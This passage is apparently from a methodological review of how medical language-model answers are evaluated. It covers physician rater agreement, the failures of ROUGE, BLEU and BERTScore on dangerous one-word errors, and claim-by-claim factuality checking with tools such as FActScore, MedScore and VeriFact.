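**Side-by-side preference** is good at detecting small differences between models, because a doctor may be unable to say whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 but still know which of two answers is better. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) used this format to compare GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, Kocaman's own company. Doctors saw the answers unlabelled and in shuffled order. They could choose either answer, "neutral", or "none" if neither was good enough. The "none" option matters for safety because, without it, a dangerous answer can count as a win if the other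 answer is more dangerous.

For factuality in summaries of clinical text, the doctors preferred the company's smaller model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. But when three doctors rated the same cases, they barely agreed on which model was more factual. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version. These values are rough, because the ICC is meant for numbers and "none" doesn't fit naturally on a scale from one model to the other. Even so, of the three qualities in the study, the ratings were least reliable for factuality, which matters most here, and most reliable for conciseness.

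Hosseini and colleagues also had doctors compare answers, with two doctors judging each batch of 100 questions. Kappa for correctness, calculated from their published agreement figures, ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 across the four batches. Most disagreements were mild, with one doctor preferring an answer and the other calling it a tie. The doctors chose opposite winners in only about 5–7% of their paired votes.

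The wording of a comparison limits what it can show. Hosseini and colleagues merged earlier questions about the extent and the likelihood of harm into one, which asked which answer was more likely to cause harm. A vote therefore can't distinguish a small chance of death from a large chance of nausea. On the advice of doctors, they also merged missing content and unnecessary content into one criterion, "efficiency", so a model could lose for either fault.

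**Sentence-by-sentence marking** takes the most work and gives the most specific results. Asgari and colleagues used a platform called CREOLA to mark notes that a model wrote from recorded consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence in each note, and whether the note included every clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements. They classed an error as "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

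| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors | Errors per note (450 notes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 0.4 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 3.8 |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although the omission rate was only about twice the hallucination rate, because the two rates have different denominators. The transcripts also contain greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note, so the share of relevant information lost must be higher than 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues point out that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 17%). But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

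The percentages are averages over 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts for GPT-4, so they don't describe any one product. Some changes made the notes much worse. When the model was told to extract a list of facts first, it produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under an earlier prompt. One of the best versions had no major omissions in 25 notes, but up to 11% of its notes could still contain one, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The team also improved its prompts on the same kind of mock consultation, and all its members worked for Tortus AI, the company developing the product.

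CREOLA measures whether a note is faithful to the consultation transcript, not whether it is factually accurate. If the doctor gave the wrong dose and the note repeats it, the sentence passes. A chatbot's advice to a patient has no transcript to compare it with, so raters need an expert list of what the advice should include before they can mark omissions consistently.

### When two doctors flag different harms

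Suppose two doctors each flag 5 of 100 answers as harmful and share 2 of those flags. They disagree about 6 answers, so raw agreement is 94%. Each doctor passes 95% of the answers, so chance alone would give 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% agreement, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

This kappa is unstable because so few answers were harmful. If the doctors had agreed on 3 flagged answers, it would have been 0.58, and if they had agreed on only 1, it would have been 0.16. A single answer can therefore change the raters' measured agreement from poor to respectable.

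It helps to report agreement separately for harmful and safe answers. The two doctors gave 10 harm flags in total. Four of these, two from each doctor, were on answers that both had flagged, so agreement on harm is 40%. Of their 190 safe ratings, 184 were on answers that both had rated safe, so agreement on safety is 97%.

The doctors' disagreement also makes the harm rate uncertain. It is 2% if both doctors must flag an answer, and 8% if one flag is enough. For a safety test, every flagged answer should go to adjudication, because one doctor may have noticed a real harm that the other missed. Both doctors may also have missed some harmful answers. If all the flags are correct and the doctors miss harms independently, each doctor finds about two in five harmful answers, which suggests 12 or 13 in total, including 4 or 5 that neither flagged. But the doctors' misses are probably not independent,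 since some harms are harder for everyone to see, and that would leave even more harmful answers unflagged.

In the last batch of Hosseini and colleagues' data, the two doctors agreed 81% of the time about which answer was riskier. Chance alone would have produced 82% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

### Why doctors disagree

The largest study of these disagreements uses HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly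 0.36. Agreement was also modest among the clinicians who rated answers for MedHELM, with an ICC of 0.43.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each mark as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and used a mixed model to estimate the sources of variance in the marks. Differences in how strict physicians generally are accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Excluding unusual raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the share of split votes by 0.06 percentage points.

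The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad replies on which they agreed, because the model has no term for the individual reply. Two marks that differ have a variance of 0.5, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations, so disagreement contributes roughly 0.11 of the 0.148 unexplained variance. The rest, about a quarter, probably comes from differences in quality on which the physicians agreed.

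The most useful finding concerns conversations that a separate group of physicians had tagged as uncertain. They tagged some as lacking information, as when a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen but doesn't say whether she is pregnant. They tagged others as having enough information but no settled medical answer, as when trials haven't shown which of two treatments is better.

| Type of conversation | Share of judgements split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
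|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | Reference |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while unsettled evidence made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians fill gaps in context with different assumptions. For example, if one pictures a pregnant woman and another doesn't, they may rate the same reply differently. When the evidence is unsettled, they may all agree that a good reply should say so.

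When raters disagree a lot, evaluators should check the cases for missing details before replacing the raters. If a detail was left out by accident, they should add it. If it is missing because real patients leave it out, adding it would make the test less realistic. The marking guide should instead say how a good reply handles the missing detail, for example by asking about pregnancy before recommending a drug.

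Filling the gaps in these conversations won't remove most of the disagreement between physicians. The uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, and nobody has tested whether filling the gaps increases agreement. Disagreement was above average for criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%), where a wrong rating could matter a great deal. Evaluators should report how often physicians disagree on such criteria and get extra ratings for them.

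Some of the rest may be inconsistency within each doctor, but HealthBench can't show how much, because almost all the combinations had only two raters and no physician marked the same one twice. CLEVER's three doctors changed about 17% of their labels when they repeated their ratings after two weeks, far less than one would expect from how little they agreed with one another on factuality. Their disagreement therefore seems to come partly from stable differences in judgement, not just carelessness, although three doctors are too few to be sure.

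### Long and fluent answers

A long answer is more likely to include what a rater is looking for, and a confident, well-organised one can seem more reliable than it is. Gandini and colleagues suspect that their experts' trust scores partly reflected how the answers were structured and how certain they sounded. Claude's very long answers scored well on comprehensiveness but had the lowest clarity scores of the five chatbots.

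The clearest measurements of how answer length affects ratings come from model judges, so they show how the effect works but not how strongly it affects doctors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of medical questions, and up to 3 places better in longer conversations. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varied length directly by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length.

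Evaluators can check whether answer length affects ratings by comparing only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this when comparing the MeditronFO model with MedGemma-27B, another medical model. One language model used as a judge preferred MeditronFO's answer in 52.8% of all pairs, but in only 48.1% of pairs where the answers' lengths were within 20% of each other. This small difference was enough to change which model appeared better.

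Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality. If the longer answer is the one that mentions the girlfriend, it deserves its higher score. Hosseini and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting answers to three sentences, but that leaves little room for allergies, partners and follow-up tests, so their results are weak evidence about omissions in answers of normal length. It is better to ask raters separately what is missing and what is superfluous. Evaluators can also plant a few test answers among the real ones. Padding some of these with true but useless sentences shows whether raters reward length. Putting a wrong dose in other, fluent answers and counting how often raters miss it helps estimate how many real errors they may be missing.

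### What the ratings cost

Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note. At that rate, two readings of 450 notes cost about £4,500, excluding the senior clinicians' time. More complicated ratings cost more. Tam and colleagues found that studies with more raters tended to have fewer answers.

The best number of raters per answer depends on the aim. If a single rater's ICC is 0.4, averaging six raters brings it to 0.8, because 6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8. Six ratings of 130 answers are 780 ratings, or 65 hours of doctors' time at five minutes each. That may be worthwhile for judging whether one model's answers are better than another's. For finding rare harms, a better plan is usually to have two doctors read three times as many answers and to bring in more raters for any answer that either doctor flags. The extra raters should also see a few answers that both doctors passed, so that the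 evaluators can find out what the first two tend to miss.

### Is a consensus the truth?

The final label an answer gets after adjudication can still be wrong. As Gandini and colleagues note, a consensus is what experts agree on at a particular time. Three doctors who trained before 2021, for example, might all agree on the wrong label because they accept that azithromycin is as good a first choice as doxycycline for chlamydia. Checking a current guideline would settle the matter better than asking a fourth doctor.

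Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to the most senior person. In the CREOLA study, the senior clinicians with the final say were on the company's own team. Outside adjudicators would have made the result more convincing, even if these clinicians judged fairly.

Judgements of harm are harder to settle than judgements of fact, because guidelines don't usually specify whether a particular omission is moderate or severe. If well-informed doctors still disagree after discussing the same facts, forcing them to agree on one label discards information. A model that sides with the minority is then marked wrong, even if its choice was defensible. Evaluators should publish the doctors' first independent ratings alongside the final ones, and state whether each change was based on a source or only on discussion.

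## Comparing an answer with a reference text: ROUGE, BERTScore and their limits

Doctors take a long time to rate answers, and they have to do it again for every new version of a model. It takes less work to have an expert write or approve one good answer to each question, the *reference answer*, and let a program calculate how similar each model's answer is to it. This kind of score is called a *reference-based metric*, and the best-known ones are ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. All three measure similarity, which is a fair substitute for accuracy only if wrong answers look very different from right ones, but in medicine a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single word.

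### Counting shared words

ROUGE dates from 2004, and its purpose was to judge automatic summaries. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Words in the answer that are not in the reference lower precision, and words in the reference that are missing from the answer lower recall. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

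ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference is "Stop metformin, continue ramipril" and the model writes "Stop ramipril, continue metformin". ROUGE-1 is 1.0, the maximum, because the words are the same. ROUGE-L is 0.5 because at most two of the four words line up in order, and ROUGE-2 is 0 because the two texts share no pair of neighbouring words. A "ROUGE score" therefore means little unless readers know which version was used and whether the score is recall or F1.

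BLEU is two years older and comes from machine translation. It uses only precision, calculated for runs of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄). Very short answers can have high precision, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is e^(1 − r/c) if an answer of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, and 1 otherwise. Evaluators usually pool the counts over a whole test set, because a single sentence scores zero if it shares no run of four words with its reference.

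### A dangerous answer that scores well

Metformin, a common diabetes drug, leaves the body through the kidneys. The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. When it falls below 30, doctors stop metformin because the drug can accumulate and contribute to a dangerous build-up of acid. Suppose the reference answer is "Stop metformin because eGFR is below 30", and two models give these answers:

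| Answer | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue metformin because eGFR is below 30" (dangerous) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| "Discontinue the drug, kidney function is too poor for it" (correct) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The dangerous answer and the reference have seven words each and share six of them in the same order. Precision and recall are both 6/7, so ROUGE-L is 0.86. The correct answer has ten words and shares only "is" with the reference. Its precision is 1/10 and its recall 1/7, which gives an F1 of 0.12. Anyone choosing between the models by these scores would pick the one whose answer keeps the patient on the drug.

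Every word has the same weight, so getting the drug's name wrong lowers the score no more than replacing "because" with "since". "Stop metoprolol because eGFR is below 30" also scores 0.86, although following it would leave the patient on metformin and stop a heart drug that people should not stop suddenly.

### Matching vectors instead of words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give paraphrases credit that they don't get from metrics that count matching words. In one of their examples, where the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

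BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to split both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The program then finds the best match for each token in the other text:

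precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any answer token

F1 is calculated as before. An optional weighting makes rare words such as "metformin" count for more than common ones such as "is". Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped significantly with image captions, but only sometimes and slightly with translations.

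In the metformin example, BERTScore would narrow the gap between the two answers but still rank the dangerous one above the correct paraphrase. It raises the paraphrase's score considerably, because "discontinue" can match "stop" and "drug" can match "metformin". But six of the seven words in the dangerous answer have an identical partner in the reference, with a cosine close to 1, so that answer would score about 6/7, or 0.86, even if "continue" resembled nothing in the reference. "Continue" and "stop" probably have similar vectors, because they occur in similar sentences. If their cosine were 0.8, the dangerous answer would score (6 + 0.8)/7 = 0.97. The paraphrase would need an average cosine above 0.97 to score higher, which is hardly possible when it has only one word in common with the reference.

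Tests outside medicine found the same weakness. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations with one word swapped for its opposite still scored about 0.85 on average. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with 20 sentence pairs, in which BERTScore stayed high when one sentence negated the other.

BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial sentences that differed in their figures, and it did no better than chance (49% accuracy). It scored 2% and 20% as almost equivalent, partly because the language model breaks numbers into pieces and partly because the matching ignores their size. Using a version of BERT trained on financial text didn't help. The same mechanism would apply to 5 mg and 50 mg, and the *FinNuE* result suggests that a medically trained BERT wouldn't solve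 the problem.

BERTScore values are also easy to misread because they fall in a narrow range, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of a note is right. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) scored clinical notes from three current models, each in four configurations. Over the twelve runs, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.42 to 0.54, while BERTScore ranged only from 0.860 to 0.879.

Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the score with a baseline b, the average for randomly paired sentences:

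rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.85, Faisal's range would become roughly 0.07 to 0.19. Rescaling spreads the scores out but doesn't change the models' ranking.

### Planting errors on purpose

A direct way to test a metric is to plant an error in a correct text and see how far the score falls. A good metric's score should fall sharply when the error is dangerous and hardly at all when the change is harmless.

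*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on chest X-ray reports. A language model rewrote real reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as a finding's location, size or presence. For each aspect, some changes could affect a patient's care and some could not. For instance, changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm is dangerous, while calling it a "lesion" instead of a "mass" is harmless. Experienced clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports.

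| Metric (0–100) | Dangerous changes (should score low) | Harmless changes (should score high) |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

All three general metrics gave higher scores to the dangerous reports. So did RadGraph-F1, a radiology metric that compares the findings and body parts named in two reports. GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors, gave the two groups almost the same score.

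Part of the gap comes from the design. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs but often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed phrase, so that general similarity would not inflate the harmless pairs' scores. A changed word is a smaller share of a full report than of a short phrase. The experiment shows that the score depends mainly on how much of the text has changed, not that these metrics score dangerous changes higher than harmless ones of the same size. The high scores for dangerous errors are the more worrying result because real reports are long. Wrong sizes and distances averaged 95.8 on ROUGE-L and 99.1 on BERTScore.

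The contrast is clearest for negation, where ROUGE-L averaged 88.7 for dangerous changes and 46.6 for harmless ones. One dangerous change turns "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) into "Pneumothorax is present". A harmless one turns "No pleural effusion is seen" into "There is no definite pleural effusion".

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues arranged rewritten reports in five groups of increasing severity. Scores should have fallen at every step, but on all the metrics they rose at two. Reports with a single dangerous error scored higher than those with small harmless inaccuracies, and reports that contradicted themselves scored higher than those with several dangerous errors. Each group had only four reports, so the exact pattern is uncertain. As before, the likely cause is that the more serious errors at those two steps changed less of the text.

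*Beyond Fluency* (2026) found something similar in reports of spine MRI scans. Reversing a negation lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same as paraphrasing did, and giving the wrong location for a finding lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%.

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) used notes that software had written from recorded consultations. One planted error moved a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history, where a treatment the doctor is only planning can look like one the patient has already had. The move left ROUGE-1 unchanged to three decimal places because the note still contained the same words. Deleting text at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081, so it does respond to missing text. ROUGE-L takes account of word order and would have registered the move.

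Planted errors also need to be checked, and *ReEvalMed* used clinicians to do this. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes a language model that was supposed to insert a severe omission into a radiology report but returned the report unchanged. When asked for a negation error, the model only replaced "In comparison with" with "Compared with". If such failures stay in the test set, a metric that correctly gives them a high score will seem to have missed an error.

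### Several right answers

Many clinical questions have more than one good answer. Apixaban and dabigatran, for example, are both standard drugs for preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If the reference is "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily", the acceptable alternative "Start dabigatran 150 mg twice daily" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.67, while "Start apixaban 150 mg twice daily", a thirtyfold overdose, gets 0.83.

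The usual remedy is to write several references, compare the answer with each and keep the highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this for image captions, with about five references each. A second reference for dabigatran would raise the acceptable alternative's score to 1.0, but the overdose would still score 0.83. Writing enough references also becomes impractical as answers get longer. An answer that makes four separate points, each with three acceptable versions, has 3⁴ = 81 acceptable combinations, not counting rephrased sentences.

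### Short answers, long answers and omissions

Length affects ROUGE-L even when the advice is right. If the reference is "Stop metformin because eGFR is below 30", the answer "Stop metformin" scores only 0.44 because it omits the reason. An answer that repeats the whole reference and adds 14 words about a replacement drug and a repeat blood test scores about 0.5. Both score far below "Continue metformin because eGFR is below 30", which gives the opposite instruction but scores 0.86.

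A single error has little effect on the score of a long text. Changing one word of a 300-word note lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.003. The language models behind BERTScore typically accept at most 512 tokens, and the standard software drops the rest, so an error near the end of a long note may not affect the score. McKinney and colleagues think both kinds of metric are often inadequate for the longer answers that language models usually give.

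Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeLLM* how this can favour the less safe system. They had a language model answer 96 questions about acute care by selecting text from a London hospital's guidelines. In one method, LINES, they told the model to choose line numbers and include a line when in doubt. In another, Safety, they told it to select the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and covered anything critical to safety. Clinicians then compared the answers with the guidelines, without seeing the reference answers.

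| | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 109 | 45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Word precision | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Word recall | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Answers with a major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Answers with a major unnecessary addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Safety scored higher than LINES on ROUGE-L, although 16 of its answers, or one in six, had a major omission and none of the LINES answers did. The references averaged 39 words, so the longer LINES answers lost precision. One Safety answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, covered the main treatment but left out the accompanying stomach-protecting drug and the cardiology follow-up. The ratings are limited because the three clinicians were all on the research team and overlapped on only 12 questions, but the difference in major omissions is large.

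Word recall ranked the two methods correctly. When omissions matter most, evaluators should report recall separately and not rely on F1, which combines recall with precision. But recall cannot be the only measure, because a system that returned the entire guideline would score almost perfectly and be useless in an emergency.

### Where resemblance is enough

Researchers still use these metrics partly because they are fast and cost almost nothing to run. Zhang and colleagues calculated BERTScore for 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card, and BLEU took 5.4 seconds. With fixed settings, the same texts always get the same score, and there is no need to recruit doctors or choose a model judge. Reporting these metrics also makes it easier to compare new results with older ones. *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of finding and correcting medical errors in three languages,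 still reports ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore.

ROUGE and BERTScore work best when an answer is short and has only one correct wording, such as a test result that the model has to copy from a record. Even then, an exact comparison of the drug, number and unit is often better, because it gives no partial credit for the wrong dose.

Extraction tasks are also suitable if the reference is copied text. In *SafeLLM*, the references for the hospital guidelines were lines from the source, and a method that told the model to copy the relevant sentences had a ROUGE-L of 0.75. On a second set of guidelines, for which clinicians had written the references in their own words, the same model and method scored 0.41. The second guidelines were also longer, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but scores from the two sets are not comparable.

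Similarity scores can be misleading when a model has to correct a single wrong sentence, because that sentence may already be almost identical to the right one. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) scores such corrections by averaging ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings. If a record says "Continue metformin because eGFR is below 30" and the reference changes only "Continue" to "Stop", a model that returns the sentence unchanged gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.86. *MedRECT* (2025) avoids part of this problem by giving zero when a model fails to flag the error. A model that flags the sentence but corrects it wrongly can still score well, so evaluators should check the corrected words directly or subtract the score that the unchanged sentence would get.

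These metrics are perhaps best used for regression checks, which test whether an update has made a system worse. The questions, references and house style stay the same, so many of the biases described above affect both versions equally. In Faisal's study, switching on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode lowered the average of seven automatic metrics from 0.515 to 0.454. Two model judges also gave the notes clearly lower marks, which suggests that more than the wording had changed. But the judges also saw the reference notes, so their marks were not fully independent of the metrics, and no clinician rated the notes. Faisal also acknowledges that automatic metrics correlate only weakly with experts' judgements of clinical text.

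A regression check is valid only if the scoring settings stay the same. *MedRECT*, for example, reports how it splits text into words, which language model it uses for BERTScore and that it does not rescale the result. Word splitting can affect the score because a program that splits English only at spaces may treat "30" and "30." as different words. Evaluators should run the old version twice to see how much its score varies by chance. If the new version's score is lower by more than that, a doctor should read the answers whose scores fell furthest. Even if the average score is unchanged, someone should check every answer in which a drug name, a number or a "not" has changed.

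## Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking splits an answer into single statements and compares each one with evidence. It can find one wrong dose in a long answer, an error that would barely change a similarity score. The method became popular through FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Language models carry out nearly all of this process, so evaluators can check thousands of answers, but each step adds errors.

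### From an answer to a score

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the insulin pump: "This is probably chlamydia. The standard treatment is a week of doxycycline. Azithromycin is an alternative, but it cures slightly fewer people." The check then has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, such as "It cures slightly fewer people".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone: "Azithromycin cures slightly fewer people with chlamydia than doxycycline does." This step is called decontextualisation.
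3. A search program retrieves passages about the claim from guidelines, the medical literature or the patient's record.
4. A model judge, here called the verifier, reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it.
5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

The usual score is factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

A model could reach 100% by making one safe statement, so the original FActScore lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims. A better way to detect missing content is to measure recall, which needs a list of facts that the answer should contain:

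recall = required facts that the answer states / all required facts

F1 combines the two in the same way as for ROUGE.

An unsupported claim may contradict the evidence, or the evidence may simply not mention it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, penalise contradictions more heavily. They compare AI answers with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of the research on a clinical question. If S of n claims are supported and C are contradicted,

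precision = (S/n) × (1 − C/n)

An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.80 if the review doesn't mention the other four, and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 if the review contradicts all four.

Jung and colleagues also remove claims that are irrelevant or redundant. Two doctors examined 469 of the resulting claims and found that 96% were faithful to the original sentence. But those sentences came from formal research conclusions, which are easier to split than advice to a patient.

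### Why medical advice is harder to split than a biography

A sentence in a biography, such as "Michael Collins was a pilot", usually makes sense alone, but medical answers are full of conditions, instructions and reassurance. In one answer, a doctor wrote that *if* some tests were rare, the patient's own doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's method turned this into "The tests are rare", which the doctor never said, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which leaves out the condition. The same mistake could turn "If you are pregnant, don't take doxycycline" into a general warning against the drug.

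*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) changes the splitting step to avoid such mistakes. Its prompt describes the common faults and gives eight worked examples from medical answers instead of biographies. The model also receives the text around each sentence, so it can keep conditions and replace vague words such as "it". It rewrites instructions as statements, which are easier to compare with a textbook, and leaves out remarks that no source could confirm, such as "Your pain can be very tiring".

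They tested the method on answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. A language model had added explanations and sympathetic remarks to the doctors' replies without changing the recommendations. VeriScore, the third method in the table, is an earlier adaptation of FActScore for more varied texts.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in three hand-checked answers |
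|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 |

FActScore produced the most claims, but most of those in the hand-checked answers were unusable. VeriScore's claims were nearly all valid, but it produced so few that much of the advice went unchecked. MedScore produced twice as many valid claims as FActScore and three times as many as VeriScore. Only three answers were checked by hand, which is too few to estimate these shares precisely, though the differences are large.

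The choice of evidence also affects the score. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their sources because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television series. Scores for the same answers ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on the splitting method, the evidence and the models used. A factuality score of 90% therefore means little by itself, and two models' scores are comparable only if evaluators used exactly the same procedure for both.

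Clinical notes are also hard to split into separate facts because they are full of technical terms and vary widely in form. For *FactEHR* (2025), Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues had several language models split 2,168 notes of four types from three hospital systems. The resulting dataset has 987,266 pairs of texts for testing whether one supports the other. Gemini generated highly relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 generated fewer and was inconsistent.

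Such differences can change a score even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a note contains one wrong statement. The note scores 90% if the splitter produces ten claims, including the wrong one, and 95% if it produces twenty. If the splitter leaves out the wrong statement, the note scores 100%. Evaluators should therefore check whether the claims are correct, and also compare a sample of them with the original text to count what is missing.

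### When claims should stay together

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide a mistake in the link between them. Suppose an answer says, "Stop metformin because your eGFR is 55." The patient's eGFR may be 55, and poor kidney function is a reason to stop metformin. But 55 is well above the threshold of 30 for stopping it, so the advice is wrong even though each claim looks correct on its own.

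Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, tested whether verifiers do better with larger units, which they call snippets. They started with 276 answers to consumer-health questions and exam-style cases, in which doctors had marked 5,755 claims as true or false. Six annotators grouped these claims into 2,524 snippets. They kept claims together in three situations:

- A list makes sense only as a set, such as the features of a disease.
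- One claim is a cause or condition of another.
- A conclusion depends on findings that the answer has just stated.

They left standalone facts separate and didn't merge claims about different topics. They also kept a false claim apart from the true claims around it, because a verifier might overlook the false one in a mostly correct snippet.

The main measure was F1 for detecting false statements. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, F1 rose from 0.321 for single claims to 0.431 for human-made snippets and 0.429 for snippets that GPT-5.4 had grouped automatically. With Llama 3.3 70B as the verifier, F1 rose only from 0.316 to 0.331 with the human-made snippets and fell to 0.235 with the automatic ones. Grouping claims is therefore worthwhile only if the verifier can reason well about several linked statements.

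Of the three kinds of grouped claims, causes and conditions benefited most, as the metformin example would suggest. Some of the improvement came from clearer wording, because the annotators also rewrote the snippets. When Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the single claims without grouping them, they got about a quarter of the improvement for claims that belonged together, so the rest seems to come from the grouping.

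Even an F1 of 0.431 is low for a safety check. If the verifier flagged exactly as many snippets as were false, it would find 43% of the false ones, and 57% of its flags would be mistaken. Letting the verifier search the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, raised F1 on a separate test set only from 0.491 to 0.497. Accepting only verdicts with at least 90% stated confidence raised F1 to 0.552 but left 39% of the snippets without a verdict. Newer models may do better, but evaluators should test them before relying on them.

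A weak verifier also makes good and bad answers look more alike. Let p be the true share of correct claims, a the share of correct claims that the verifier rejects, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. The reported precision is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a checker rejects 10% of correct claims and accepts 50% of incorrect ones, a model with 95% correct claims scores 88%, and one with 90% correct claims scores 86%. The second model has twice the error rate, but its score is only two points lower.

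### Medical knowledge and the patient's record

A medical textbook can't show whether a man has had a gonorrhoea test, and his record can't show which antibiotic works best. Evaluators need to decide which kind of source each claim requires:

| Claim in an answer to the man with the insulin pump | Medical knowledge | His record |
|---|---|---|
| "Doxycycline is the standard treatment for chlamydia." | Supports it | Not the right source |
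| "Your gonorrhoea test was negative." | Not the right source | Contains no such test |
| "Ciprofloxacin is a suitable antibiotic for you." | Needed for the drug's risks and uses | Needed for his diabetes and insulin |

The last claim needs both sources. To capture such cases, Iqbal and colleagues labelled each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in question. The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). The patient-specific labels are less reliable, because annotators agreed less on them (kappa 0.47, compared with 0.66 for the general labels) and had backgrounds in biomedical language processing, not clinical practice.

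VeriFact checks only against the record, so it measures faithfulness. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, used intensive-care records from 100 patients. For each patient they had two summaries of the hospital stay, one by the original doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. They split each summary both into sentences and into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. (The later release of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, has 13,070.)

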